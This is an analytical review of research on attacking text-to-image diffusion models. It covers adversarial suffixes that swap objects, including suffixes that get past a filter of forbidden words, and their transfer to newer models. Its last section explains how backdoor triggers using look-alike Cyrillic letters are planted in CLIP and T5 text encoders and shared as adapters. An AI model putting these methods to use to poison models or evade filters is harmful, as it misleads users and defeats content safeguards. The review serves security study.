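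As in the museum example, the suffix doesn't change CLIP's outputs at the original words. But in a prompt as short as "A swan swimming in a lake", about 70 of the 77 positions are outside those words, so the score can rise a lot while the output at "swan" stays the same.

### Replacing one token or several

Both of the paper's search methods use the gradient to list promising tokens for each position in the suffix. The single-token method, a version of greedy coordinate gradient, runs for 100 steps. At each step it makes 512 new prompts, each with one randomly chosen replacement from those lists, and keeps the prompt with the highest score. The multiple-token method starts by replacing the whole suffix at every step, then gradually lowers each token's chance of replacement to 25%, at which point a new prompt has 1.25 new tokens on average.

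With the same computing budget, multiple-token search succeeded in 26.4% of attacks and single-token search in 24.4%. The difference is 20 attacks out of 1,000 per method, or about one standard error if the attacks were independent, which is too small to establish which method is better. Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge that the single-token method might catch up with more computation.

They attribute the difference to CLIP's weak sensitivity to word order, citing earlier work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues on how models such as CLIP treat a caption much like a bag of words, capturing which words occur but little about how those words relate. If tokens barely interact, a search can replace several at once without one replacement interfering with another. This would be riskier in a large language model, where each word's effect depends more on its neighbours.

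This explains why replacing several tokens at once does no harm, but it explains less well why doing so would help. If the tokens' effects added up, single-token search could improve the five positions one after another, and 100 steps should be plenty. Shuffling the tokens of successful suffixes would test the role of word order more directly.

### What counts as a swap

The main test has 100 swaps, made from 50 hand-written pairs of sentences used in both directions. Shahgir and colleagues ran the search ten times for each swap and generated five pictures from each suffix. A suffix succeeds only if at least three of the five match the target. A picture that shows both the cabin and the backpack doesn't count as a match.

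The three-of-five test is much stricter than Zhang, Wang and Liu's requirement of at least one hit in ten pictures. A suffix that works on 30% of seeds would pass the three-of-five test only 16% of the time, but would almost always produce at least one hit in ten pictures.

To choose an automatic judge, Shahgir and colleagues had three people label 200 random samples by ticking the source text, the target text, both or neither. The raters' pairwise agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.66 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The researchers then measured how often four models matched the raters' majority on whether an attack had succeeded. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, matched it in 86% of cases, and LLaVA-1.5, a similar model, in 83%. Two CLIP models matched it in 70% and 68%, even though the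 researchers had tuned the CLIP thresholds on the human labels.

The CLIP figures are worse than they look. If about a quarter of the sampled pictures were successes, roughly as in the full test, a classifier that labeled every picture a failure would be right about 75% of the time. This is a good reason to distrust attack results based only on CLIP scores.

Shahgir and colleagues used InstructBLIP for the full test. Its random errors should largely cancel out in the majority vote. A consistent error, such as failing to recognise a particular object, could make one direction look harder than the other, but it would have to be very large to produce the differences they found.

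### Which object wins

The table lists each swap in its easier direction where there is one. The percentages are shares of ten attacks.

| Scene | Swap | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | Horse to swan | 90% | 0% |
| Swimming in an aquarium | Fish to turtle | 90% | 0% |
| On a mountain | Cabin to backpack | 90% | 20% |
| In the sky at sunset | Plane to hot air balloon | 80% | 0% |
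| Doodle on a blackboard | Dog to light bulb | 80% | 0% |
| An owl in this place | Forest to shopping mall | 70% | 0% |
| On a tree branch | Birdhouse to jack-o'-lantern | 60% | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | Human to robot | 60% | 0% |
| Reading a book in a library | Man to woman | 70% | 50% |
| With a treasure chest | Dragon to knight | 0% | 0% |

Ten attacks per direction is a small sample, but it is enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between swan and horse. If direction made no difference, all nine successes would be in the same direction only about once in 8,400 times. Even with 50 pairs to choose from, a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

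Shahgir and colleagues first suspected that the more natural sentence wins, since swans swim in lakes more often than horses do. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it:

$$PPL(x_{1:n}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, for example, the perplexity would be 20. The difference in perplexity between the target and the source, measured with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, had a correlation of only 0.05 with the success rate of the swap, so it barely predicts success.

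The examples also count against the idea. An owl in a forest is surely more natural than an owl in a shopping mall, yet Stable Diffusion favors the mall. People would expect a fish in an aquarium, but the model is strongly biased towards a turtle. Shahgir and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Two measurements that predict success

Their better predictors come from Stable Diffusion itself. The first is the base success rate, the share of pictures that match the target prompt when there is no attack at all:

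$$BSR = \frac{\text{successful generations}}{\text{generation attempts}}$$

If Stable Diffusion often fails at "A dragon guarding a treasure" when someone types that sentence, a suffix on another prompt is unlikely to do better. The study estimated how often the model succeeds at each sentence by generating 64 pictures from it. The success rate averaged 0.82 for the hand-written sentences, and a rate of 0.9 or more counted as high. With 64 pictures, the standard error near that threshold is almost four percentage points, so some sentences probably landed on the wrong side of it.

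The second predictor starts from a prompt with a gap, such as "A ___ swimming in a lake", where a padding token stands in for the noun. Shahgir and colleagues call this the baseline, $x^B$. They then compare how far the target and the source are from it. With $d$ as cosine distance, one minus the cosine similarity, the baseline distance difference is

$$\Delta_2 = d\big(\mathcal{H}(x^T), \mathcal{H}(x^B)\big) - d\big(\mathcal{H}(x^S), \mathcal{H}(x^B)\big)$$

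A negative value means that the target is closer to the baseline than the source is. The paper writes "cos" instead of $d$ and elsewhere defines cosine as similarity, which would reverse the meaning of the sign. But its results make sense only if "cos" means distance here. The value for changing a turtle into a fish is +0.05, and the fish should be further from the baseline if the model prefers a turtle.

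Reversing a swap flips the sign of $\Delta_2$, so $\Delta_2$ is negative for half of the swaps. On average, 40% of attacks succeeded when $\Delta_2$ was negative and 12% when it was positive. Combining the two measurements separates the swaps further by success rate. The table gives the average rate, with the number of swaps in brackets.

| Base success rate of target | Closer to the baseline | Hand-written, version 2.1 | Hand-written, version 1.4 | COCO captions, version 2.1 |
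|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Target | 60.0% (27) | 55.3% (19) | 34.9% (239) |
| High | Source | 17.1% (31) | 25.0% (24) | 21.3% (226) |
| Low | Target | 17.4% (23) | 11.9% (31) | 12.9% (260) |
| Low | Source | 4.7% (19) | 6.2% (26) | 8.7% (274) |
| All | | 26.4% | 21.8% | 18.9% |

In the first two rows, Stable Diffusion reliably draws the target when asked, yet version 2.1 made the swap 60% of the time in one group and 17% in the other. Difficulty in drawing the target therefore can't fully explain why swaps fail. The same pattern appears in version 1.4, which has a different text encoder.

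But $\Delta_2$ is only a rough guide to whether any single swap will succeed. Its correlation with success on the hand-written sentences is −0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. The correlation for the base success rate is 0.28.

The captions are a tougher test because Shahgir and colleagues didn't write them with swaps in mind. They started with 5,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs that people described. Software replaced the first noun in each caption with a plausible alternative from a language model. After filtering out synonyms and nouns that can't be pictured, they sampled 500 pairs and tested each in both directions.

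The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 55 percentage points to 26. Averaged over the groups, attacks succeeded 23% of the time when the target was closer to the baseline and 14% when the source was, so direction mattered less than in the hand-written set. The effect of the base success rate weakened less, with attacks succeeding 28% of the time for targets that the model draws reliably and 11% for the rest. The automatic swaps often produced scenes that Stable Diffusion can't draw well, and their average base success rate was only 0.70. The 60% figure therefore best describes short, simple sentences.

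The baseline is also questionable. Padding normally comes after the end of a prompt, so Stable Diffusion has had little training on padding tokens in the middle of a sentence. The average encoding of many different nouns in the same gap would be a more neutral baseline.

### When the suffix names the target

Many of the successful suffixes contain the target word. The suffix that produces the robot includes "robot", and the one that produces the hot air balloon includes "balloon". Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and say that producing true adversarial attacks wasn't a central aim. When they banned "castle", the search found suffixes containing "palace", "chateau", "fort" or the split spelling "cast le". They report that the ban did not make the attack less effective.

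In *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*, Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the same method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and did find that barring the target word from the suffix lowered the success rate. For swaps between common nouns, it fell from 65% to 51%.

These rates don't mean that their attack was stronger than the original. They used ten added tokens and counted a swap as successful if any of five suffixes worked. If each suffix had a 26.4% chance, at least one of five would succeed 78% of the time. Their automatic measure was also a CLIP score, the weakest kind of evaluator in Shahgir and colleagues' comparison.

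Other results suggest that a swap needs a meaningful word. Shahgir and colleagues tried suffixes made only of single characters, as in Zhuang and colleagues' attack. These could remove the man from "a snake and a young man", but couldn't move a bee from a flower to a leaf. Shahariar and colleagues found that a suffix built to make a cup blue also worked on prompts for red, yellow and orange cups. This would make sense if the suffix adds "blue" to the prompt rather than exploiting a quirk of one sentence.

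Naming the target isn't always enough, though. "Chained porsche" turns a red panda in a forest into a car, but changing a guitar in a music store to a piano required all five tokens of "serendipity upright three bank piano", a combination found by the search that worked better than "piano" alone.

Colours are even harder to swap. Shahgir and colleagues failed every time they tried to turn a red car blue. In Shahariar and colleagues' tests, 29% of adjective swaps succeeded, compared with 15% of verb swaps and 3% of adverb swaps. An attack meant to turn a purple grape green often produced a mixture of the two colours, so the suffix had added green without removing purple.

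When the suffix contains the target word, the prompt names both objects, but the picture has room for only one. If a suffix containing "swan" is added to a prompt about a horse, the swan replaces the horse, but adding "horse" to a prompt about a swan leaves the swan in place. On this reading, the experiment measures which of two named objects Stable Diffusion is more likely to draw, and the attack is one way to reveal that bias. Adding only the target's name by hand, in both directions, would test this. If the same object appeared each time, the bias would exist without any optimization.

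The winners in the table may be favoured because their pictures vary less. Hot air balloons, jack-o'-lanterns, swans and light bulbs each look much alike from one picture to the next, while planes, dogs and fish vary a lot. Jeong and Lee found that a concept learned from less varied pictures crowds out others more strongly, and they traced this to the denoiser. The same bias could favour the swan. Ten chosen examples can't establish that, but it would be easy to test by measuring how much each noun's pictures vary and checking whether the less varied noun tends to win.

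The encoder probably contributes too, because $\Delta_2$ is computed only from its outputs and still predicts success to some extent. The searches' final scores could help separate the two causes. If the search from swan to horse scored as high as the reverse search and the pictures still showed a swan, the denoiser would be the more likely cause. A much lower score would mean that none of the tested suffixes moved the encoding far enough.

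It is less clear whether newer models have the same bias. Shahgir and colleagues tested the asymmetry only on Stable Diffusion and say it is an open question whether it extends to other models. *MMDT* (2025), a benchmark for the safety and reliability of models that handle text and images, reports that the best model it tested, Flux, averaged only 61.6% accuracy on a set of difficult adversarial prompts. Optimized prompts therefore remain a problem, but this average doesn't measure whether a swap works better in one direction than in the other.

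Such a comparison would be especially useful for models that use T5, because a suffix could change the encoding of "swan" itself. If the horse still couldn't replace the swan, the failure would need an explanation other than the fixed encoding of the original noun.

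## Guiding an attack by pictures as well as words, and carrying it to other models

*On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMP-Attack, named for its "multi-modal priors". The attack is guided by both the encoding of a target sentence, which Shahgir and colleagues had used to guide their suffixes, and pictures of the target, which Zhang, Wang and Liu had used for theirs. It adds four tokens to a prompt such as "a photo of car" so that Stable Diffusion generates a bird and no car.

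### Sentences group by template, pictures by subject

The idea came from an experiment with 400 prompts. Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 sentence templates, such as "a ___ is sitting on a bench in a park", and filled each gap with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" in turn. They embedded every prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, then generated pictures from the prompts and embedded those with CLIP's image encoder.

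Yang and colleagues viewed the results with t-SNE, a method that turns long lists of numbers into a two-dimensional map, keeping neighbours together where possible. On the map of the text embeddings, the four subjects were mixed together, because prompts from the same template could land close together whatever their subject. On the map of the picture embeddings, each subject had its own cluster. t-SNE can create or hide structure, but they also measured the distances between 12 of the prompts directly and found the same pattern.

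A toy calculation shows why this matters to an attacker. Suppose a text embedding has a template part and a subject part at right angles to each other, with the template part twice as long. Two prompts with the same template and different subjects then have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2+1^2} = 0.8$$

while two prompts about the same subject in different templates have a similarity of only 0.2. The cat on the bench would be much closer to a dog on the bench than to a cat on a cliff. A search that rewards closeness to a sentence about a dog on a bench can therefore get most of its reward from the bench.

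Yang and colleagues see this difference as a possible misalignment between text and images. But it is partly what a text encoder should produce, since one that ignored the bench couldn't guide a model to draw it. Stable Diffusion, which made the pictures, also leaves things out. If it dropped the bench from some pictures and the cliff from others, they would cluster by subject even under an image encoder that is sensitive to backgrounds.

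### Two targets and one weight

The attacker needs one reference picture of the target, such as a bird, and the sentence "a photo of bird". Let $r$ be CLIP's embedding of the picture, $q$ its embedding of the sentence, and $v$ its embedding of the full prompt with the suffix. The search maximises

$$\cos(v, r) + \lambda \cos(v, q)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the sentence counts. As with Zhang, Wang and Liu's ten pictures, the targets combine into a single direction, and $\lambda$ turns it from the picture towards the sentence. Nothing in the formula pushes the prompt away from "car". The car has to disappear as a side effect.

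Another drawback of the text target in these experiments is that the clean prompt "a photo of car" and the target "a photo of bird" share a template. The two are therefore probably close before the search begins, and any added word may move the prompt further from the template.

The search works much like Zhang, Wang and Liu's proxy embedding, but it returns the best suffix found in 10,000 steps rather than the last one. One suffix takes about six minutes on a single graphics card. A detector found the target in 87.2% of pictures when all four positions started as the permitted word nearest to the target, 82.0% when they started as random words, and 78.3% when they started as copies of the end marker.

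Yang and colleagues tried eight values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When $\lambda$ is 0, only the picture guides the attack. Success rose slowly as $\lambda$ increased to 0.1, then fell rapidly. They conclude that the picture matters more than the text.

The best weight doesn't establish that by itself, because cosine similarity varies much more between two texts than between a text and a picture. In the results of Xia and colleagues, for example, similarities between two texts ran from 0.185 to 1, while those between texts and pictures ran from 0.149 to 0.331. With $\lambda = 1$ the sentence could dominate the sum, so 0.1 may be closer to an even balance than it looks. The ablation also has no run that uses only the sentence.

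### What counts as a success

Yang and colleagues paired each of five categories (car, dog, person, bird and knife) with every other as original and target, which gives 20 pairs. They optimized one suffix per pair and generated 100 pictures from it, for a total of 2,000 pictures for each attack on each model. They then ran an object detector (Faster R-CNN) on each picture and counted a success only if it found the target and didn't find the original. They call this measure "BOTH".

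This is one of the better measures in the literature. It separates adding an object from removing one, and the detector isn't a CLIP model.

| Model | Attack | Original gone | Target found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 1.4 | Four random tokens | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | Genetic search, text target | 19.7% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| 1.4 | Greedy coordinate gradient, text target | 49.9% | 51.0% | 43.2% |
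| 1.4 | MMP-Attack | 92.0% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| 2.1 | None | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 2.1 | Four random tokens | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 2.1 | Genetic search, text target | 18.7% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| 2.1 | Greedy coordinate gradient, text target | 47.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| 2.1 | MMP-Attack | 95.2% | 91.0% | 86.4% |

The genetic search is Zhuang and colleagues' attack, reversed to move toward the target sentence and allowed 32 characters instead of five. The greedy coordinate gradient search comes from MMA-Diffusion, an attack designed for forbidden content. Yang and colleagues gave it about twice as much time as their own attack.

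These two rows come closest to testing guidance by the sentence alone, and they suggest it works poorly. But they also use different search methods from MMP-Attack. Williams and colleagues had found that greedy coordinate gradient recovered prompts less well than a search with a continuous copy, so some of the gap probably comes from the optimizer. Running MMP-Attack's own search on the sentence alone would separate the effect of the optimizer from the effect of leaving out the picture.

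The 2,000 pictures also come from only 20 suffixes. If each suffix either always worked or never did, the standard error on 81.8% would be almost nine percentage points. An error of that size is much too small to explain the lead over the other attacks.

MMP-Attack succeeded in 86.4% of pictures on version 2.1, far above the 17.9% that Zhang, Wang and Liu reached on the same model with five added tokens, even though MMP-Attack also requires the original object to be gone. But a prompt like "a photo of car" contains a single object and no scene. Zhang, Wang and Liu had to override sentences like the one about a lion roaring in the savannah, and their targets included peonies and vampires. Their matching loss is essentially MMP-Attack's objective with $\lambda = 0$ and ten reference pictures instead of one. The text target is therefore unlikely to account for most of the difference, and MMP-Attack's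 shorter prompts and more common targets are likelier explanations.

### The "cheating" suffix

Yang and colleagues imitated a service that blocks sensitive words by removing the 20 tokens nearest to each target in the text encoder's lookup table. For "bird", this removed "birds" and "eagle" but also "phone" and "knowledge". It left "tern", "finch" and "hummingbird", which the search found. All four bird suffixes for version 2.1 name a bird, and all eight dog suffixes, over both versions, contain "terrier", "terriers", "chihuahua" or "mutt". The suffix "fiercely buick solved belonged" turns a bird into a car, and the suffixes that produce a person tend to contain names, such as "denzel" or "andre washington".

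Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a "cheating suffix". They also say that simply appending the target object to the prompt "does not work", but they give no figures. If they are right, the search does more than get round the list of forbidden words. In one example they show, "Rwby migration reed mone" turns a car into a bird, but each of the four words alone still produces a car.

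They describe all four words as unrelated to birds. That's hard to accept for "migration", and many birds nest in reeds. "Rwby", the title of an animated series, is stranger, and it appears in three of the four bird suffixes for version 1.4. The example suggests that weak associations can add up. But it compares one added word with four, so it can't show whether the particular combination matters or only the amount of added text.

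It also isn't clear what "does not work" means. If "a photo of car bird" produces a car with a bird on its roof, the attack fails by this measure because the car is still there. Shahgir and colleagues' swaps suggest that the outcome varies from pair to pair, since some objects disappear from the image as soon as another is named.

The default search starts from four copies of the permitted word nearest to the target. The paper doesn't report results for this starting suffix alone, which would have been a good control. Generating 100 pictures from it for each pair would have shown how much of the success comes from repeating a word close to the target, and how much comes from the 10,000 search steps that follow.

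The suffixes don't depend much on the prompt they were built for. Yang and colleagues tried each suffix for version 1.4 on the three other original prompts. One built to turn a dog into a person ("hall actor transitions denzel") also turned cars, birds and knives into people in 99% of pictures, though one built to turn a knife into a car worked in only 34%. Like Shahariar and colleagues' result with a suffix for blue cups, this suggests that a suffix works mainly by adding a strong prompt for its target.

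### From one version to another

Suffixes built on version 1.4 succeeded in 50.4% of pictures on version 2.1, and suffixes built on 2.1 succeeded in 66.8% on 1.4. Both rates are well below the attack's success rate on the model it was built for, but higher than that of every other attack in the table, even though those attacks had direct access to the text encoder they targeted.

Suffixes transferred from version 1.4 to 2.1 often disrupted the prompt without supplying the new object. They removed the original object from 72.3% of pictures but replaced it with the target in only 50.4%, so in 21.9% the original was gone and the detector found no target. In the other direction, the rates were 71.3% and 66.8%, so this happened in only 4.5%. Perhaps the 2.1 suffixes transfer better because they contain more recognizable words for their targets, such as "finch" where the 1.4 suffixes have "rwby".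 With 20 suffixes in each direction, though, the difference between 50.4% and 66.8% could be chance.

The two versions use different text encoders, so a shared encoder can't explain why the attack transfers. They do have similar denoisers, and they share a vocabulary, a training method and the English language. Any model that has learned what a terrier is will tend to draw a dog when the prompt mentions terriers, so the attack can transfer even if the models have no defect in common.

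Other work fits this plainer explanation. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a search for ordinary-language prompts that produce pictures an image classifier gets wrong. The researchers built 50 such prompts on Midjourney and 50 on Stable Diffusion, then tried them on seven generators. The prompts' effect transferred between generators, and the researchers suggest that the meaning of certain key words was responsible. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that prompts tuned to improve pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also improved those from Stable Diffusion 3, which has T5 as an additional encoder.

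Yang and colleagues also claim that the attack transfers to commercial services, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3. For DALL-E 3, they show two successful examples but don't report how many attempts they made. A language model also rewrites the user's prompt before DALL-E 3's image generator receives it. The suffix for turning a knife into a dog was "terriers staffers portrait django", which the language model could easily have rewritten as a request for a terrier. The two examples are therefore weak evidence about DALL-E 3's own text encoder.

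The paper gives only the averages, but sorting the suffixes by how openly they name the target would be a fairer test of shared weaknesses. If "rwby migration reed mone" transferred as well as "tongue pied chihuahua terrier", that would be evidence of a quirk that both CLIP models share.

### Models with a different kind of text encoder

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 differ less from each other than from current designs, which *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) describes. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 join the outputs of two CLIP encoders and T5 into one sequence for the denoiser. FLUX.1 takes its text tokens from T5 alone and uses CLIP only for a single summary vector, which scales and shifts values inside the denoiser.

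MMP-Attack can't be applied to T5 without changes, because T5 was trained without an image encoder, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) points out. T5 has no embedding for a picture of a bird, so $\cos(v, r)$ has no meaning for it. The attacker can still use the sentence target but loses the image target, which seemed to matter more.

An attacker can in principle target several encoders at once. SDXL has two CLIP encoders, and *Robustness in Both Domains* describes a search for character changes that make their embeddings, on average, as different as possible from those of the original prompt. Adding T5 to such a search would be harder because T5 splits text into different tokens from CLIP, so the attacker would need one string that works with both tokenizers.

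*Generative Models* (2026) gives a common account in which CLIP determines what appears and in what style, while T5 handles grammar, layout and spelling. If this is right, a suffix that misleads only the CLIP encoders could still swap a car for a bird in Stable Diffusion 3.

The evidence is mixed on how much T5 and CLIP each have to do with which objects appear. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) used 654 samples covering 67 objects to train small classifiers that detect, from the text tokens inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whether a requested object is missing from the picture. Classifiers that read the T5 tokens did well in the middle denoising steps, while those that read the CLIP tokens did poorly throughout. This suggests T5 has more to do with which objects appear than the common account allows. But the text tokens in this model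 change as the image forms, so the T5 tokens may record what the denoiser has drawn without having caused it. By contrast, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, could swap an object in Stable Diffusion 3 by planting a trigger in one of its CLIP encoders, though they had to plant triggers in all three text encoders to replace the whole picture.

Few studies have tested adversarial suffixes directly on these models. No one seems to have published an equivalent of MMP-Attack's 20 object swaps for Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 or FLUX, and Xia and colleagues' attack, from November 2025, was still tested only on version 1.4. The closest evidence comes from research on safety mechanisms, and it is mixed. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that prompt attacks that succeed on Stable Diffusion often fail on FLUX, and attributes this to T5. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks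 on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that prompts built on version 1.4 still succeeded more than half the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Both results could hold if attacks that work through meaning transfer between models but attacks tied to CLIP's embeddings do not.

Video generators show a similar split. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on the text embedding alone, such as Zhuang and colleagues' five characters, have little effect on video models. But when the search scored each candidate change by the finished video, replacing or adding a single word could badly damage the output of all four models tested. The newer systems are still sensitive to wording, but a shift in the text embedding seems to be a poor predictor of their output.

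More researchers have tested ordinary changes of wording, and the results depend heavily on the measure. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* reported slight drops in average score, from 33.44 to 32.58 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 32.05 to 32.00 for FLUX 1.1 Pro. In *MetaLogic*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared pictures from pairs of prompts with the same logical content, such as "There is a cat and a dog" and "There is a dog and a cat". In 59% of cases for FLUX.1 dev and 71% for DALL-E 3, the pictures differed in which objects were present, how many there were or where they were placed.

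That sounds like extreme sensitivity to wording, but ordinary mistakes can produce the same figure. Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of its pictures wrong whatever the wording, and no two mistakes are alike. Two pictures then disagree with probability

$$1-(1-e)^2$$

which reaches 59% when $e$ is only 36%. Error rates of that size are plausible. Vemishetty (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, found that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and two variants of 3.5 struggled to draw one simple geometric shape in a stated position. An attack on these models would need a clean-prompt baseline as much as one on version 1.4 does.

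Yang and colleagues published all 40 of their suffixes, so a first test could run them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 100 seeds each, which would take only 4,000 pictures. Repeating the test with the T5 encoder switched off, which Stable Diffusion 3 was designed to allow, would show whether T5 protects the original object.

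## Hidden triggers planted in the text encoder

An optimized suffix exploits an existing weakness in the text encoder, but an attacker who controls the encoder's weights can add a new one, called a backdoor. The altered encoder seems to work normally until a victim's ordinary-looking prompt contains the trigger, which makes the model generate what the attacker chose.

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) were the first to plant a hidden trigger in the text encoder of an image generator. The title refers to a prank in which a link unexpectedly opens a Rick Astley music video. In their opening example, a prompt about a boat on a lake produces pictures of Astley.

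They assume that the attacker downloads a public encoder, alters it and publishes the result on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, in a GitHub repository, or at a web address that resembles the genuine one. Many users follow online tutorials and run the code as given, including the model's download address. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, also warn that open platforms make it easier to spread manipulated models. Stable Diffusion's modular design helps the attacker too, because the encoder can be altered without access to the denoiser. Most systems keep the encoder frozen, so the planted behaviour doesn't have to survive further training.

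The trigger still has to get into the prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool could insert it while offering to improve people's prompts, and Chen and colleagues point out that users often copy prompts from strangers. If the trigger were an everyday word, users would type it themselves, but then many would see the wrong picture and someone would probably notice.

### Why a look-alike letter

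The Latin "o", the Cyrillic "о" and the Greek "ο" look the same on most screens, but Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives each a different one. If someone replaces the "o" in "boat" with the Cyrillic "о", a reader sees nothing wrong, but the tokenizer receives a different string and can't use its token for "boat".

Such a letter also works well as a trigger because it almost never appears in English prompts, so the backdoor rarely activates by accident. The attacker can also change the encoder's response to that letter without much effect on ordinary text. Emojis and whole words work too. Scanning prompts for non-Latin letters is easy, but Struppek and colleagues note that this would probably miss emojis and acronyms. It would also flag every legitimate prompt written in Russian or Greek.

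### Two aims in one training run

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of the encoder. One, $E$, stays fixed and serves as the reference. They train the other, $\tilde E$, with two losses. The first plants the trigger:

$$L_{plant} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\big(E(y_t),\ \tilde E(v \oplus t)\big)$$

Here $v$ is a caption from a batch $X$, $v \oplus t$ is the same caption with the trigger inserted, $y_t$ is the text whose picture the attacker wants, and $d$ is the negative cosine similarity. Whatever the caption is about, its embedding should match that of the target text once it contains the trigger. The second loss preserves normal behaviour on a separate batch $X'$ of untouched captions $w$:

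$$L_{keep} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} d\big(E(w),\ \tilde E(w)\big)$$

Training minimises $L_{keep} + \beta L_{plant}$, with $\beta = 0.1$ in the main experiments. It needs only captions, not images, and planting one trigger takes less than two minutes. If $y_t$ is a fixed sentence, the trigger replaces the whole scene. If $y_t$ is the original caption plus an attribute, such as "black and white photo", the trigger changes only that attribute.

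The table shows why the attack needs both losses. The results are averages over five target sentences, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and triggers that replace the whole scene. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is for pictures from clean prompts, and lower is better. The last column comes from labeling photographs with each text encoder paired with CLIP's original image encoder.

| Training | Triggered text, similarity to target | Clean text, similarity to original encoder | Triggered pictures, CLIP score with target | FID | Photographs labelled correctly |
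|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 1.00 | | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Preserving loss only | 0.26 | 0.99 | 15.7 | 17.68 | 69.1% |
| Both losses | 0.89 | 0.98 | 30.8 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| Planting loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 29.1 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

With both losses, triggered prompts match the target about as well as prompts that ask for it directly, with a CLIP score of 30.3 on a larger set of targets. In the second row, a control without the planting loss, the odd letter doesn't produce the target, so the attack doesn't depend on an existing quirk of that letter.

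Struppek and colleagues report no attack success rate, because they consider success too qualitative to measure that way. They report a "z-score" of 102, which measures how much more similar triggered prompts are to one another than clean prompts are. However, their formula divides by the variance, whereas an ordinary z-score divides by the standard deviation. If the average similarity rose by 0.8, a score of 102 would imply a variance of about 0.008 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. The rise would then be about nine standard deviations, which is still very large.

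The attack sometimes leaves part of the original scene in the picture, particularly when the trigger is in an extra keyword, which usually comes at the end of the prompt. This is probably because a trigger there can't affect CLIP's outputs for earlier words, such as "a boat on a lake". The preserving loss keeps those outputs close to normal, and the denoiser still receives them.

Struppek and colleagues planted 32 triggers in a single encoder, each with its own target. All of them worked, with only a slight loss of labelling accuracy.

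### Three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5-XXL, so tampering with one might not be enough. Chen and colleagues planted a Cyrillic "о" trigger in each encoder separately, using the same two losses, then generated images with every combination of altered and original encoders. They looked for the fewest altered encoders that worked as well as altering all three.

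They also tested whether the attacker has to retrain whole encoders or can train low-rank adapters instead. These adapters leave the original weights unchanged and add the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, an adapter of rank 4 has 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The last column gives the number of trained parameters as a share of the 5.6 billion parameters in the three encoders.

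| What the trigger changes | Encoders altered | Success, full retraining of these encoders | Success, adapters | Share of parameters trained with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 0.20% |
| One object | Larger CLIP (ViT-bigG) | 100% | 99% | 0.11% |
| Style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% | 100% | 0.14% |
| Action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% | 77% | 0.14% |

Altering only the two CLIP encoders replaces the whole picture in 70% of cases, so an unaltered T5 gives some protection against that attack, but it gives no visible protection against a change of style. Changing an action, such as "pointing" to "holding", is hard even with all three encoders altered, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the denoiser also shapes how objects interact.

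The object test may understate T5's ability to preserve the original object. The trigger was always the "o" in "dog", the word for the object to be replaced. An unaltered T5 may not recognise "dog" with a Cyrillic letter in it, and then it could not help keep the dog in the image. The action test has the same problem, since the trigger was always in "pointing". Moving the trigger to another word, such as "sofa", would show whether T5 can preserve the object when the object's name is left intact.

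The success rates also don't measure how much of the original picture remains. The test for whole-picture attacks used a vision-language model to detect the target, and the test for object attacks used a classifier to detect the new object. A picture that still contained the original content, such as one with both a dog and a cup, could therefore count as a success.

But adapters make the attack easier to distribute. At two bytes per number, the adapter for the object attack would be about 13 megabytes, and people often share adapters as add-ons for models that users already have. A user could download the genuine Stable Diffusion 3 and still get the trigger from an adapter.

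### Damage to prompts without the trigger

Struppek and colleagues judged normal behaviour by averages over thousands of ordinary captions. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that such averages hide damage near the attacker's target. They used the *Rickrolling* method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make a trigger produce black-and-white pictures. The altered model sometimes failed to produce that style when a prompt asked for it without the trigger. For example, "A black and white photo of a cat" came out in colour.

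This might not show up in an average. Suppose 1% of captions mention black and white, and the similarity between their old and new embeddings falls from 0.98 to 0.78. The average over all captions then falls by only 0.002.

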